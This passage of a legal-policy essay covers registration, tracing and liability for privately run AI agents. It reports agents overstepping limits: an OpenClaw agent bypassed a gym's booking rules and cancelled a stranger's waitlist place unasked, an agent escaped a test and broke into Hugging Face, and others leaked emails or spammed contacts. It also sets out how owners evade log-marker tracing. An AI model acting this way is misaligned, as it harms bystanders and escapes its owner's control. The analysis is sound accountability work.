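The design relies on a company to run the AI system and attach the ID. Chan and colleagues say they have not worked out how people who run their own systems would take part. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. Their working definition of an instance also leaves out memory, which an OpenClaw agent keeps even when its owner changes models. Rathbun would have collected a series of accurate IDs from several providers, none of which covered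 the whole agent.

A self-run agent's identity has to stay with the agent and its owner when the model changes. Arbel and his co-authors propose a national register that stores each algorithmic corporation's public key. When one of the corporation's agents makes a purchase, it signs the request with a matching private key, and the seller checks the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. The credential can also carry limits. For example, one copy may only read settings while another may spend up to $100, and a transaction outside the limits fails. Browsers already verify websites in much the same way billions of times a day.

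*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) combines a key of this kind with a "fingerprint" of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour over time, and a cryptographic link to the human who delegated the task. The delegation link matters most to a victim. A model fingerprint would be inconvenient for an owner who changes models every week, and two strangers who run the same open-weight model would share it.

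Credentials should probably also expire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on, with a fresh check when the underlying model changes. It also says organisations should decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which it was authorised. If an agent's owner died, an expiry date would eventually cut the agent off from any service that required a valid credential, even if its server kept running.

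Ken Huang and colleagues proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025, and the domain registrar GoDaddy has since adopted it. It draws on the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the locations of computers. An agent gets a structured name and a certificate tied to an internet domain, so others can look it up and check that it is genuine. This suits a company that wants customers to find its real agent. A victim can use it to trace an agent to whoever controls the domain, but registrars commonly hide the names of private customers from the public.

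### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a national scheme. Its standard GB/Z 185-2026 has seven parts, on topics ranging from the overall architecture to how agents call tools. The second part covers identity codes. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), a catalogue entry, dates it to 22 May 2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), more than 70 companies helped write the series.

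An agent first applies to a registration service provider, which verifies it. The provider then opens an account for the agent, allocates a unique code, and issues credentials. Two agents authenticate each other before working together. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Revocation would stop an agent from dealing with agents that follow the standard, because it would no longer have valid credentials, but the agent could still email a stranger.

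The scheme has been published and may already be in use on a small scale. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, an account written for European companies, reports that the documents are guidance for now, but that the national standards body plans to recruit organisations to test the identity codes and then make those parts mandatory. 0dev's *China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity* says more than 2,000 codes have already been issued, all to "key industry agents", but the site is anonymous and gives no source. Even if the number is right, it is far smaller than the 17,000 owners in Moltbook's leaked database.

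The ministry's explanation is mostly about factories, offices and public services, where agents from different suppliers need to work together. It covers the verification of agents at length but includes little about verifying the people behind them. A code unique to each agent provides the first of the two links a court needs. The second depends on what the registration provider requires applicants to prove, and the ministry does not seem to have had in mind applicants such as a hobbyist running an agent on a home computer.

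The EU's AI Act sets up a database for high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it omits agents outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, probably the majority. The paper also describes Werbach's proposal for tiered registration. A basic registration would give an agent an identifier, while a fuller one would record its function, the party responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. The responsible party would get certain legal protections in return for the fuller registration. That might attract small businesses, but a parent whose agent reads school emails would be unlikely to bother.

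European drone law is a simpler model for private owners, because operators register once and put the same number on each drone. Agents are far easier to copy than drones, so registering the owner once and using the owner's key to sign for every copy would save a lot of paperwork and still let a court identify the right person.

### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Owns This Agent?* that an agent can sometimes be traced to its owner without a register. The victim sees what the agent does but can't identify the account behind it, which is in the logs of a model provider that can't see what the agent does outside its own systems. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately investigated strange activity in its test,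 and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

In the proposed method, a police unit or a platform's abuse team, acting for the victim, puts an unusual reference code into a message or web page that the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks the model provider to search a short period of its logs for the code. A match leads to an account, whose holder the provider can warn, suspend or, under a legal order, identify.

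This method works almost perfectly if the owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation. The main difficulty was getting the marker to the model, because some agents strip down web pages before reading them.

An owner who wants to hide can use software to rewrite everything before it reaches the provider, which destroys exact codes. The researchers therefore also tried markers based on meaning and style, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. With five markers planted in each conversation, the search found 96 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones. When an opponent knew the full list of possible markers and rewrote any it found, the detection rate fell to 19 per cent. Using nine markers instead of five raised it to about 85 per cent. Rewriting also removed more than a quarter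 of the names and numbers in the messages, so an owner who hides this way gets a worse agent.

A low error rate can still produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations were under way in the period searched, a rate of 1.5 per cent would flag about 150 innocent ones. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2 per cent, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Markers of this kind match by accident more often than exact codes, which hardly ever do. They can give investigators a list of accounts to look at, but they shouldn't be enough to cut anyone off.

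The method might well have worked on Rathbun, which read and answered GitHub comments for days. GitHub could have placed a code in a comment and asked the main model providers to search for it. Because the owner switched between providers, several might have found the code, or only the one in use at the time, but one match would have been enough to identify an account. The search would have failed if the agent had been running an open-weight model at home, a case that Chocron and colleagues exclude. It would also have failed after the agent stopped running, because the agent has to read the code for the method to work.

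| System | What the victim can see | Where the name comes from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate | The plate itself | Vehicle register, on request by police or a claimant | False plates |
| Drone Remote ID | Serial number or session code, on a phone nearby | FAA, on request by police | Unregistered or very light drones |
| ID from the company running the AI | A string attached to the agent's request | That company's account records | Agents that owners run themselves |
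| Chinese identity code | The code, if the service displays it | Registration provider | Voluntary so far, and aimed at industry |
| Marker in provider logs | Nothing | Model provider's account records | Open-weight models at home, and agents that have stopped |

### Should registration be compulsory?

Arbel and his co-authors expect businesses to prefer agents with verified owners, but they don't think this preference will be enough. The victim of a deepfake never chose to deal with the agent that made it. A seller of illegal goods doesn't want to know the buyer's name, and many honest businesses would rather skip the expense of checking. Arbel and his co-authors would therefore eventually require agents that take significant public actions to carry credentials, and require businesses and platforms to check them. A firm that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

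Default registration could reach careless owners, which partly answers the objection that the owners who matter most will not register. Careless owners are not hiding from anyone, and they mostly keep the settings they are given. If agent software obtained a credential during setup, as Let's Encrypt's tools do for websites, these owners would be registered without having to do anything. Remote ID rules similarly require manufacturers to build the broadcast into most new drones. But registration would be easier to remove from free agent software, where anyone can delete a few lines of code, than the broadcast is from a drone, whose owner would have to tamper with hardware.

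Malicious owners would delete their agents' IDs. The usual reply is that banks, telephone companies and large websites would then refuse to deal with those agents. But Arbel and his co-authors promise that humans acting for themselves will face no new checks, so an unregistered agent need only claim to be human. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for an ID only from visitors who fail a test of being human, but they expect AI to get better at passing such tests. Unless platforms find better ways to detect unregistered agents, they can fully enforce the rule only by making everyone prove that they are human, including people who have never owned an agent. That would be a very heavy burden to impose to catch a few fraudsters. The case for compulsory registration is much stronger where a service already checks identity, as banks do, because it adds little extra work.

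A malicious owner could also register an agent in somebody else's name. Fraudsters already pay students to receive stolen money in their bank accounts, and they could pay them to register agents. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. But someone could also use their own ID to buy something for another person, as adults buy alcohol for minors, and Chan and colleagues think this would be hard to track or prevent. Making the registered person liable gives them a reason to refuse and gives investigators someone to question. It won't help the victim much if the registered person has no money, and it could fall hardest on people who did not understand what they were signing.

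Stolen keys would do more damage than stolen number plates, because a signature looks like proof. A thief with the owner's private key could send out agents that every bank would accept as the owner's, and the owner might have to prove in court that someone else had sent them. A thief may not even need the key, because a hijacked agent would sign its messages with a genuine credential. In *Agents of Chaos*, strangers talked OpenClaw agents into disclosing emails and reassigning administrative access. Narrow permissions, short expiry dates and quick revocation would limit the losses. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence in law, and that seems right. By contrast, Arbel and his co-authors would attribute every properly signed act to the algorithmic corporation, whichever AI system signed it. They would also limit the human owner's liability for it. Without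 that limit, the rule would be very harsh on the victim of a theft.

Registration also threatens the anonymity of people with legitimate reasons to want it, such as someone who uses an agent to ask about an illness or to publish criticism of an employer. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID without a name can still expose its user, because the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify them. Websites could track an ID across the web, as advertisers do with cookies, or rank users and refuse service to those with a poor record. The court's reasoning about drones gives little reassurance about agents, because a drone flies in the open for half an hour, whereas an agent may spend all day in its owner's correspondence.

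The best reply is to keep the ID number separate from the owner's name. Remote ID does this with its session codes, and Arbel and his co-authors compare their credential to a payment card, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows the customer. The name would be disclosed only under legal process. Their proposal isn't entirely consistent on this, since they also want changes of ownership to go on public record, as changes in land ownership do. If the public could look up every owner, the comparison with a payment card would fail. Giving an agent a new code for each service would also prevent much of the tracking, though the issuer would still need to be able to link the codes after a serious complaint. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should lead to a user, and the answer surely depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that makes telephone calls or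 moves money needs a traceable owner, but one that only reads public web pages does not.

Legal process protects people only as well as the courts and government behind it, and a government could demand a list of everyone whose agents had posted about a protest. Splitting the records between two bodies would help. One could hold the link from the agent's code to an account number, and the other the link from that number to a person, so that neither could name an owner alone. If both answer to the same ministry, though, the split protects owners from thieves and curious officials but not from the state. China's online identity service for people, which opened in July 2025, similarly lets users prove their identity to a website without giving their name, while the authorities keep the name. Having an independent judge review requests and publishing the number of requests would matter more than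 the database's design.

Compulsory naming is hardest to defend when it applies to speech, and the Rathbun case was about speech. American law protects anonymous speech but not defamation. A victim of defamation can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to disclose any identifying information it holds. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required such a claimant to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements, produce evidence for the claim, and show that the claim's strength outweighed the speaker's right to anonymity. Several other American courts have adopted similar tests. Shambaugh could have sought such an order against GitHub, though an account set up for an agent may be linked only to a disposable email address. A platform that lets agents publish could ask each owner for verified contact details, keep them confidential, and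 disclose them only when a victim meets a test like the one in *Dendrite*.

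## When a careless owner is liable

A victim who has learned the owner's name still has to prove that the owner did something wrong, which usually means proving negligence. That is difficult when the owner gave a harmless instruction and left the agent to carry it out. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported such a case, involving a booking at a gym in Melbourne. Most of the legal argument about it concerns one follow-up message.

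The owner, known publicly only as Andrew, ran OpenClaw, reportedly with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked the agent to book his morning workouts because he found it a chore. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then brought up a class for which he was fourth on the waitlist. The booking software did not check whether a person was entitled to cancel a place. To test this, the agent cancelled the place of the customer at the top of the waitlist, reported that "it actually went through", and told Andrew he was now third. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not. He later had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

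The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice on 11 August 2026, the day after the report. ASD said the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. It classed the removal as specification gaming, where an agent technically achieves the objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

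The story should be read with some caution. It comes from Andrew and his chat log, and many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The accounts also differ on the second request. Information Age reports that Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up the list, in which case the agent treated a question as an order. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up.

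### The two requests as negligence claims

Andrew was not careless when he first asked software to book a gym class, because the worst he could reasonably have expected was a booking on the wrong day. Another member may have lost out when he took places months before others could book them, but it would be very hard to prove who, or what the loss was worth. The gym has an easier claim in contract. If its membership terms limited how far ahead he could book, he broke them, however careful he was. The remedy would probably be to cancel the bookings.

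The second request puts Andrew at greater risk of liability. By then the agent had already got round one of the gym's limits, and Andrew had bookings that showed this. Unless somebody drops out, one person can move up a waitlist only if someone else moves down, so harm to another customer was now foreseeable.

Andrew probably never imagined that the agent would cancel a stranger's place, but a defendant can be liable without foreseeing the exact chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. On that reasoning, it would be enough that Andrew should have foreseen another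 customer losing a place.

The customer would have kept the place if Andrew had never mentioned the waitlist, but the claimant also has to show that Andrew's *carelessness* caused the loss. That depends on what would have happened if he had been careful. Suppose he had required the agent to get his approval before changing anything. If it had asked "Shall I cancel another customer's place?", he would presumably have refused, since he tried to undo the cancellation afterwards. If it had asked permission to test a cancellation command, he might have agreed without realising that a customer would lose their place, so an approval step protects strangers only if the owner can understand what they are approving.

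The supplier's role does not excuse Andrew. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that the system reportedly had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's bookings. A court could treat the flaw as a second cause and divide the damages between Andrew and the supplier.

The claim would still almost certainly fail, because the customer lost so little. Negligence requires actual damage, and courts are reluctant to find a duty of care where the only harm is financial. Losing a place at the top of a gym waitlist barely counts as financial harm. But if the same agent, with the same flaw, were used in a hospital's booking system, the person it removed might miss a scan that would have found a tumour. Courts readily compensate physical injury, so Andrew could face a serious claim for the same behaviour.

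### How much care is enough

The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, an American judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving nobody on board. Hand reasoned that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the resulting loss (L). The owner is careless to skip a precaution when

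B < P × L

An agent running overnight is somewhat like an unattended barge. In an invented example, an owner could make the agent wait for approval before it completes a task. Reading and answering the request costs $2 of the owner's time and prevents a 1-in-200 chance of a $1,000 loss to somebody else. The expected loss is $1,000 ÷ 200 = $5, which is more than the $2 it costs to prevent, so an owner who leaves out the approval step is careless.

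That assumes the owner reads every request. People who approve forty things a day start clicking yes without reading. If approval catches only a third of the bad actions, it prevents about $1.67 of expected loss, which is less than the $2 it costs. It has to catch 40 per cent to break even. A better arrangement is to ask for approval only when a task spends money or affects another person. If one task in ten is like that, and those tasks carry all the risk, the average cost falls from $2 to 20 cents a task while the benefit stays at $5.

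The formula also gives different results for Andrew's two requests. Suppose a waitlist place is worth $20 and approval still costs $2. Andrew should then get approval if a request has more than a 1-in-10 chance of making another customer lose a place. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary booking request, the expected loss is two cents and he doesn't need approval. If it is 1 in 5 for a request to move up the list, the expected loss is $4 and he does.

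These probabilities are made up, and a litigant would have to make them up too, because nobody publishes the rate at which private agents harm strangers. Judges seldom multiply anything. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Wrongs Act requires courts to consider much the same factors without putting numbers on them: the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the burden of taking precautions, and the usefulness of the activity that created the risk. An owner is not negligent for ignoring a risk that was unforeseeable or insignificant. The formula is most useful for showing which fact a case depends on, which for agents is usually P, the probability of harm.

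### Reasonable care for someone who cannot code

An owner with no technical training may honestly believe they took care. An English court rejected that defence in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). A farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and, when warned that it might catch fire, said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. The farmer argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, even if that judgement was poor. The court held that care is measured by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, not by each defendant's intelligence.

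Two later English cases point in different directions on how much skill ordinary prudence requires. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the same court expected only the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, not that of a paid professional. An agent that sorts its owner's own files seems closer to *Wells*. One that can message strangers, spend money or run commands against other people's websites is closer to *Nettleship*, because the people at risk never chose to rely on an amateur.

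Even the stricter standard should require only what any attentive adult can do: choose what the agent may access, have a person approve anything that affects other people, and stop the agent when somebody complains. A retired teacher should not have to audit source code, but stopping an agent takes no skill. The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, could argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack. Leaving the agent running for days after the complaints arrived is much harder to excuse.

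Andrew is not the best example of a layperson, because he works in the AI trade. A court can take account of what a defendant actually knew, and someone in that trade probably knows more than most people about how agents overreach, though it is possible to sell AI products without understanding them.

Default settings are a harder problem. OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval unless the owner changes this, and many owners will say that they left the software as they found it, like everyone else. That helps them a little, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that it is not conclusive. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast on working radios. Few tugs had them, but Hand still found the tugs' owners at fault, since a whole trade can be too slow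 to adopt a cheap precaution. An approval setting is much cheaper than a radio was in 1928. A court might reasonably be more forgiving of an owner who never knew the setting existed, particularly if the software did not mention it during setup.

### Official advice as evidence

Governments have started to advise private owners on how to use agents carefully. In its notice on the gym case, ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and to review and approve the agents' actions. It says human approval is especially important when an agent may interact with other companies' services or other users.

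That last piece of advice fits the gym case well, but the first, on choosing tasks, hardly applies. An owner who followed it would have gone ahead, because booking a gym class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive as a task can be. The risk came from what the agent could do to other people while booking the class, and guidance that sorts tasks by subject will keep missing that kind of risk.

China has guidance aimed at the same software. In March 2026 CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response team, warned that OpenClaw could misread what its user wanted and delete emails or other important data. It advised users to isolate the software and keep its control port off the public internet. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reported that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, issued a draft practice guide for OpenClaw-type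 agents at the end of that month. The draft covers installation, configuration, use and removal. It applies to individual users as well as organisations, but only for open-source agents, not commercial products. TC260 took public comments until 15 April.

None of this is law for a private owner in Melbourne or California, but a claimant could use it as evidence, as claimants in Britain use the Highway Code. A driver who breaks a rule of the Code is not automatically liable, but the claimant can rely on the breach to help prove negligence. A judge could use ASD's advice similarly, while remembering that most people have never read it. Unlike drivers, who have to learn the Code to get a licence, owners can install OpenClaw without passing a test.

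ASD wrote its notice after the gym incident, so it is not evidence of what Andrew should have known beforehand. ASD had already recommended approval points for higher-risk activities and ways to reverse what an agent has done in July, but it addressed that advice to organisations. An owner who does the same thing in 2027, after the notice, will have less of an excuse.

### Does fault leave a gap?

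Some lawyers think carelessness is the wrong thing to look for. The owner intended no harm, and nobody could have predicted the act, because the model chose its own steps. The agent chose the act, but the law does not recognise it as having a mind, so its choice cannot be a wrong. There therefore seems to be an injury without a wrongdoer. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and existing law might leave nobody to answer for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

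Weil's point is stronger for crimes than for negligence, because a negligence claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant any harm. Nor does unpredictability help an owner much if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It now often is, and an owner who claims otherwise in late 2026 will have trouble finding an expert to agree. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (February 2026) described Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who gave OpenClaw access to his messages. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. The Australian law firm Mallesons tells its clients that agents which meet an obstacle will try workarounds, sometimes "hacking their way around security measures".

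In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI systems lack intentions as humans have them. They warn that people could escape liability by using software wherever the law requires intent. They propose using objective standards, which courts already apply to people. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or ask whether they took reasonable care, without finding out what they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin hold the people who design, deploy and use the software responsible, and treat the software as a source of risk that works on those people's behalf.

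This answers the argument that a mindless agent makes liability impossible, but it does less to settle what standard of care applies. If a court compares the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person, the gym claim is easy, because no reasonable person would remove a stranger from a waitlist to see whether it worked. If the court looks only at the owner's conduct, it must again ask what Andrew should have expected. The first approach is much better for victims, but it makes owners liable for an agent's failings even when they did nothing wrong themselves, which is close to vicarious liability.

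Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, analyses the problem economically and also concludes that tort law needs refining, not replacing. He blames much of the alarm on "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology must need new law. Uncertain causation, for instance, is familiar from medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. It arises with agents because a model may act differently if someone runs the same request again, so the victim often cannot show what a more careful owner's agent would have done. Courts have handled this uncertainty in malpractice cases and can probably handle it in cases about agents too.

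Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from people who encounter one without choosing to. Sebastian Heyneman chose to rely on the agent that committed him to a sponsorship at Davos, and he could have protected himself by limiting what it could sign. The customer at the top of the waitlist had no such option and probably did not know that an agent was involved.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and it covers private owners as well as companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, overstates the act by describing it as assigning liability to the firm that deployed the agent. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. If the gym case arose in California, Andrew could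 not argue that the agent acted by itself, but he could argue that no sensible person would have expected a booking request to end this way. On the first request, he would probably win.

Negligence law ordinarily leaves some losses uncompensated, and that gap remains here. If approval in the earlier example cost $6 a task and still prevented only $5 of expected loss, an owner who skipped it would not be careless. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent would be expected to cause about 50 losses of $1,000, and strangers would bear all $50,000. Only some form of strict liability would shift that cost to the owner.

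### Hacking law and the accountability bill

If a person had cancelled a stranger's booking by exploiting a security flaw, the police might have investigated. Computer-crime laws generally depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so the absence of a guilty mind is a much bigger obstacle under those laws. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised modification of data, for example, requires the person to know that the modification is unauthorised.

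The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's instructions that its lawyers must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Some of the Act's offences cover damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but only if the person first *intentionally* entered a computer without permission. Most private claimants must also show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which a gym customer could not do.

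The American debate has mostly been about companies whose agents broke out of tests. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that nobody had directed those agents to enter another network. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, also quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive, who compares a developer that omits safeguards to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The comparison implies stricter liability than Nelson seems to intend, since the common law holds a tiger's keeper liable for an attack even if the cage was securely locked.

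Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it had not known this was possible, but nobody could say so after the third or fourth case. It would be unreasonable to expect private owners who do not follow AI news to know about those cases. The argument is much stronger when applied to what an owner has learned from their own experience. Andrew knew more when he made the second request than when he made the first, and a third request after the agent had confessed to removing a customer would look close to deliberate.

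On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the hacking statute. Their release, carried by Targeted News Service, promises that "AI agent operators and developers are held liable for hacking incidents". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that the senators had introduced the bill. It was still only a proposal at that point.

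"Operator" is the bill's word for whoever runs an agent, and the published summaries describe that person's liability in different ways:

| Source | When an operator would be liable | Effect on a private owner |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Potentially very broad, since owners know they are running an agent |
| A Taiwanese news report | They know that their agent will recklessly cause such damage | Narrow, since few owners know this in advance |
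| Hawley's plan, as he described it beforehand | They deploy the agent recklessly | In between, and dependent on the warnings the owner had |

The Taiwanese report is 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which adds that the federal Attorney General and the states' attorneys general could prosecute, and that operators would face civil as well as criminal liability. The third description comes from Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). (The bill's separate duties for developers are a matter for the firms behind the owner.)

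The differences matter because recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk. That is a state of mind, and it is hard to see how an agent without a legal mind could have one. If the court has to find recklessness in the agent, it will need something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. If the recklessness has to be the owner's, the bill is much easier to apply. Andrew would not be liable for his first request. His liability for the second would depend on whether he realised that the agent might break into the booking system again and decided to let it try. A hobbyist who gives an agent unrestricted command of a machine and never thinks about the danger might escape liability, because thoughtlessness is usually negligence, not recklessness.

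## Liability without fault and compulsory insurance: the law of vehicle owners

Negligence law leaves the victim with the loss when an agent does damage even though its owner took reasonable care. Motorists posed much the same problem a century ago. The driver who hit someone often had no money, and the car's owner, who did, could avoid liability because they had not been driving. Legislators responded by making owners liable for some accidents that were not their fault, and by requiring them to buy insurance so that there would be money to pay victims. A legislature could do both for AI agents, but vehicle law offers several quite different versions of these rules.

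### Whom the victim of a crash can claim from

At common law, an owner who merely lent someone a car was not liable for the borrower's negligent driving. New York changed this rule in 1924 to make it less harsh, according to the New York Appellate Digest, which summarises court decisions. Section 388 of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which the New York State Senate publishes under the title *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, now makes the owner liable when anyone driving with the owner's permission negligently causes death, injury or damage, even on the driver's own errand. The owner's insurance must cover this liability.

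Owners tend to deny that they gave the driver permission, so New York courts presume that they did. The New York Appellate Digest (2017) describes a case in which a man drove a car through a house and did nearly $190,000 of damage. An owner's denial alone does not defeat the presumption, even if nobody contradicts it. A similar presumption would be useful for agents, because an owner can easily say "I never told it to do that" and a stranger would struggle to disprove it.

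Section 388 still requires the victim to prove that the driver was careless, and an agent has no driver. Mondaq's *Who's liable when AI takes the wheel* explains that Tennessee treats a car's automated driving system as the driver when a court decides whether the car's owner is liable. A court could treat an agent similarly by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, would then answer for the removal as if a friend had done it with his permission.

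Germany's *Road Traffic Act* makes a vehicle's keeper liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was at fault. The only excuse is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside such as a landslide. A brake failure does not count, even if a garage serviced the car the day before. In return, the Act caps liability for one accident at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property, and a victim who wants more has to prove fault under the general law. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour are exempt from liability without fault, unless they are driving themselves.

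The US Congress instead limited the liability of rental and leasing companies. In the early 2000s, a leasing company in New York could owe millions for a customer's crash, and several large firms stopped leasing cars there. The Graves Amendment of 2005, reproduced in govinfo's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, bars states from holding a rental or leasing business liable merely because it owns the vehicle. The business remains liable for its own negligence, such as renting out a car with bad brakes, and states can still require insurance. The amendment makes sense if control is the reason for liability, since the customer has the car, but victims lose the defendant with the most money.

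In Britain, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable to whoever was hurt. The Act's official notes explain that compulsory motor insurance has historically focused on compensating victims quickly and fairly. That would be difficult if each victim had to prove a fault in a carmaker's software. Once the insurer has settled the claim, section 5 lets it recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, which can afford engineers, then handles any dispute with the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to.

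Under the 2018 Act, the insurer still has to pay an injured stranger if the accident was the direct result of a software change that the policy prohibited, or of a missing update that the owner should have known was critical to safety. The insurer can then claim the money back from the owner as far as the policy allows. The update rule would be hard on OpenClaw's owners, because the project puts out so many releases that few people could say which ones were critical.

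| Rule | Who pays the victim | Whose fault must the victim prove? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 388 | Owner or driver | The driver's | The driver had permission |
| German Road Traffic Act | Keeper | Nobody's | Caps on each accident |
| Graves Amendment | Customer who rented the car | The driver's | Only protects rental and leasing businesses |
| Britain's 2018 Act | Insurer, which can then recover from others | Nobody's | Only vehicles officially recognised as self-driving |

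According to the legal scholar James Goudkamp, the British liability rules came into force in England, Wales and Scotland in April 2021. They have had little practical effect so far, because the government had not recognised any vehicle as self-driving by the time Parliament passed a second Act in 2024.

### Self-driving cars in private hands

Most self-driving features that private owners use still need supervision. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver has to take over when it signals. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within a set area. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2. Some owners use it for 95 per cent of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026), and they are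 responsible for the car on all of them.

*Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to visit her family. Brian White, a trial lawyer, objects that the older people who would benefit most are often the least able to supervise the car. Privately owned AI agents have a similar problem, because many owners wanted one for work they could not do or check themselves.

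A driver's duty to supervise does not always protect the manufacturer. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its simpler system, even though the jury put about two-thirds of the blame on the driver. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on harm from AI agents, describes this as the first time an American jury had found the maker liable for such a crash.

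Lawmakers have started to move responsibility for cars that can drive without supervision to companies. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and it appears in a public register. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and, under section 47, commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. They lose this immunity if they fail to take over in time after the car signals that they must, or if they tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to. They also remain responsible for unpaid tolls.

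Injured people will still claim from insurers under the 2018 Act. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says the government will also be able to order a company that broke the rules to provide redress, even for "annoyance". Carrilho, in a summary updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for the whole scheme to be in operation.

The scheme depends on having one company that can vouch for the whole vehicle. The parts of an OpenClaw agent come from several sources, and the owner can change any of them in a few minutes. A firm that sells a complete agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Cowork, could plausibly take on that role, but only the owner could do so for an agent assembled at home.

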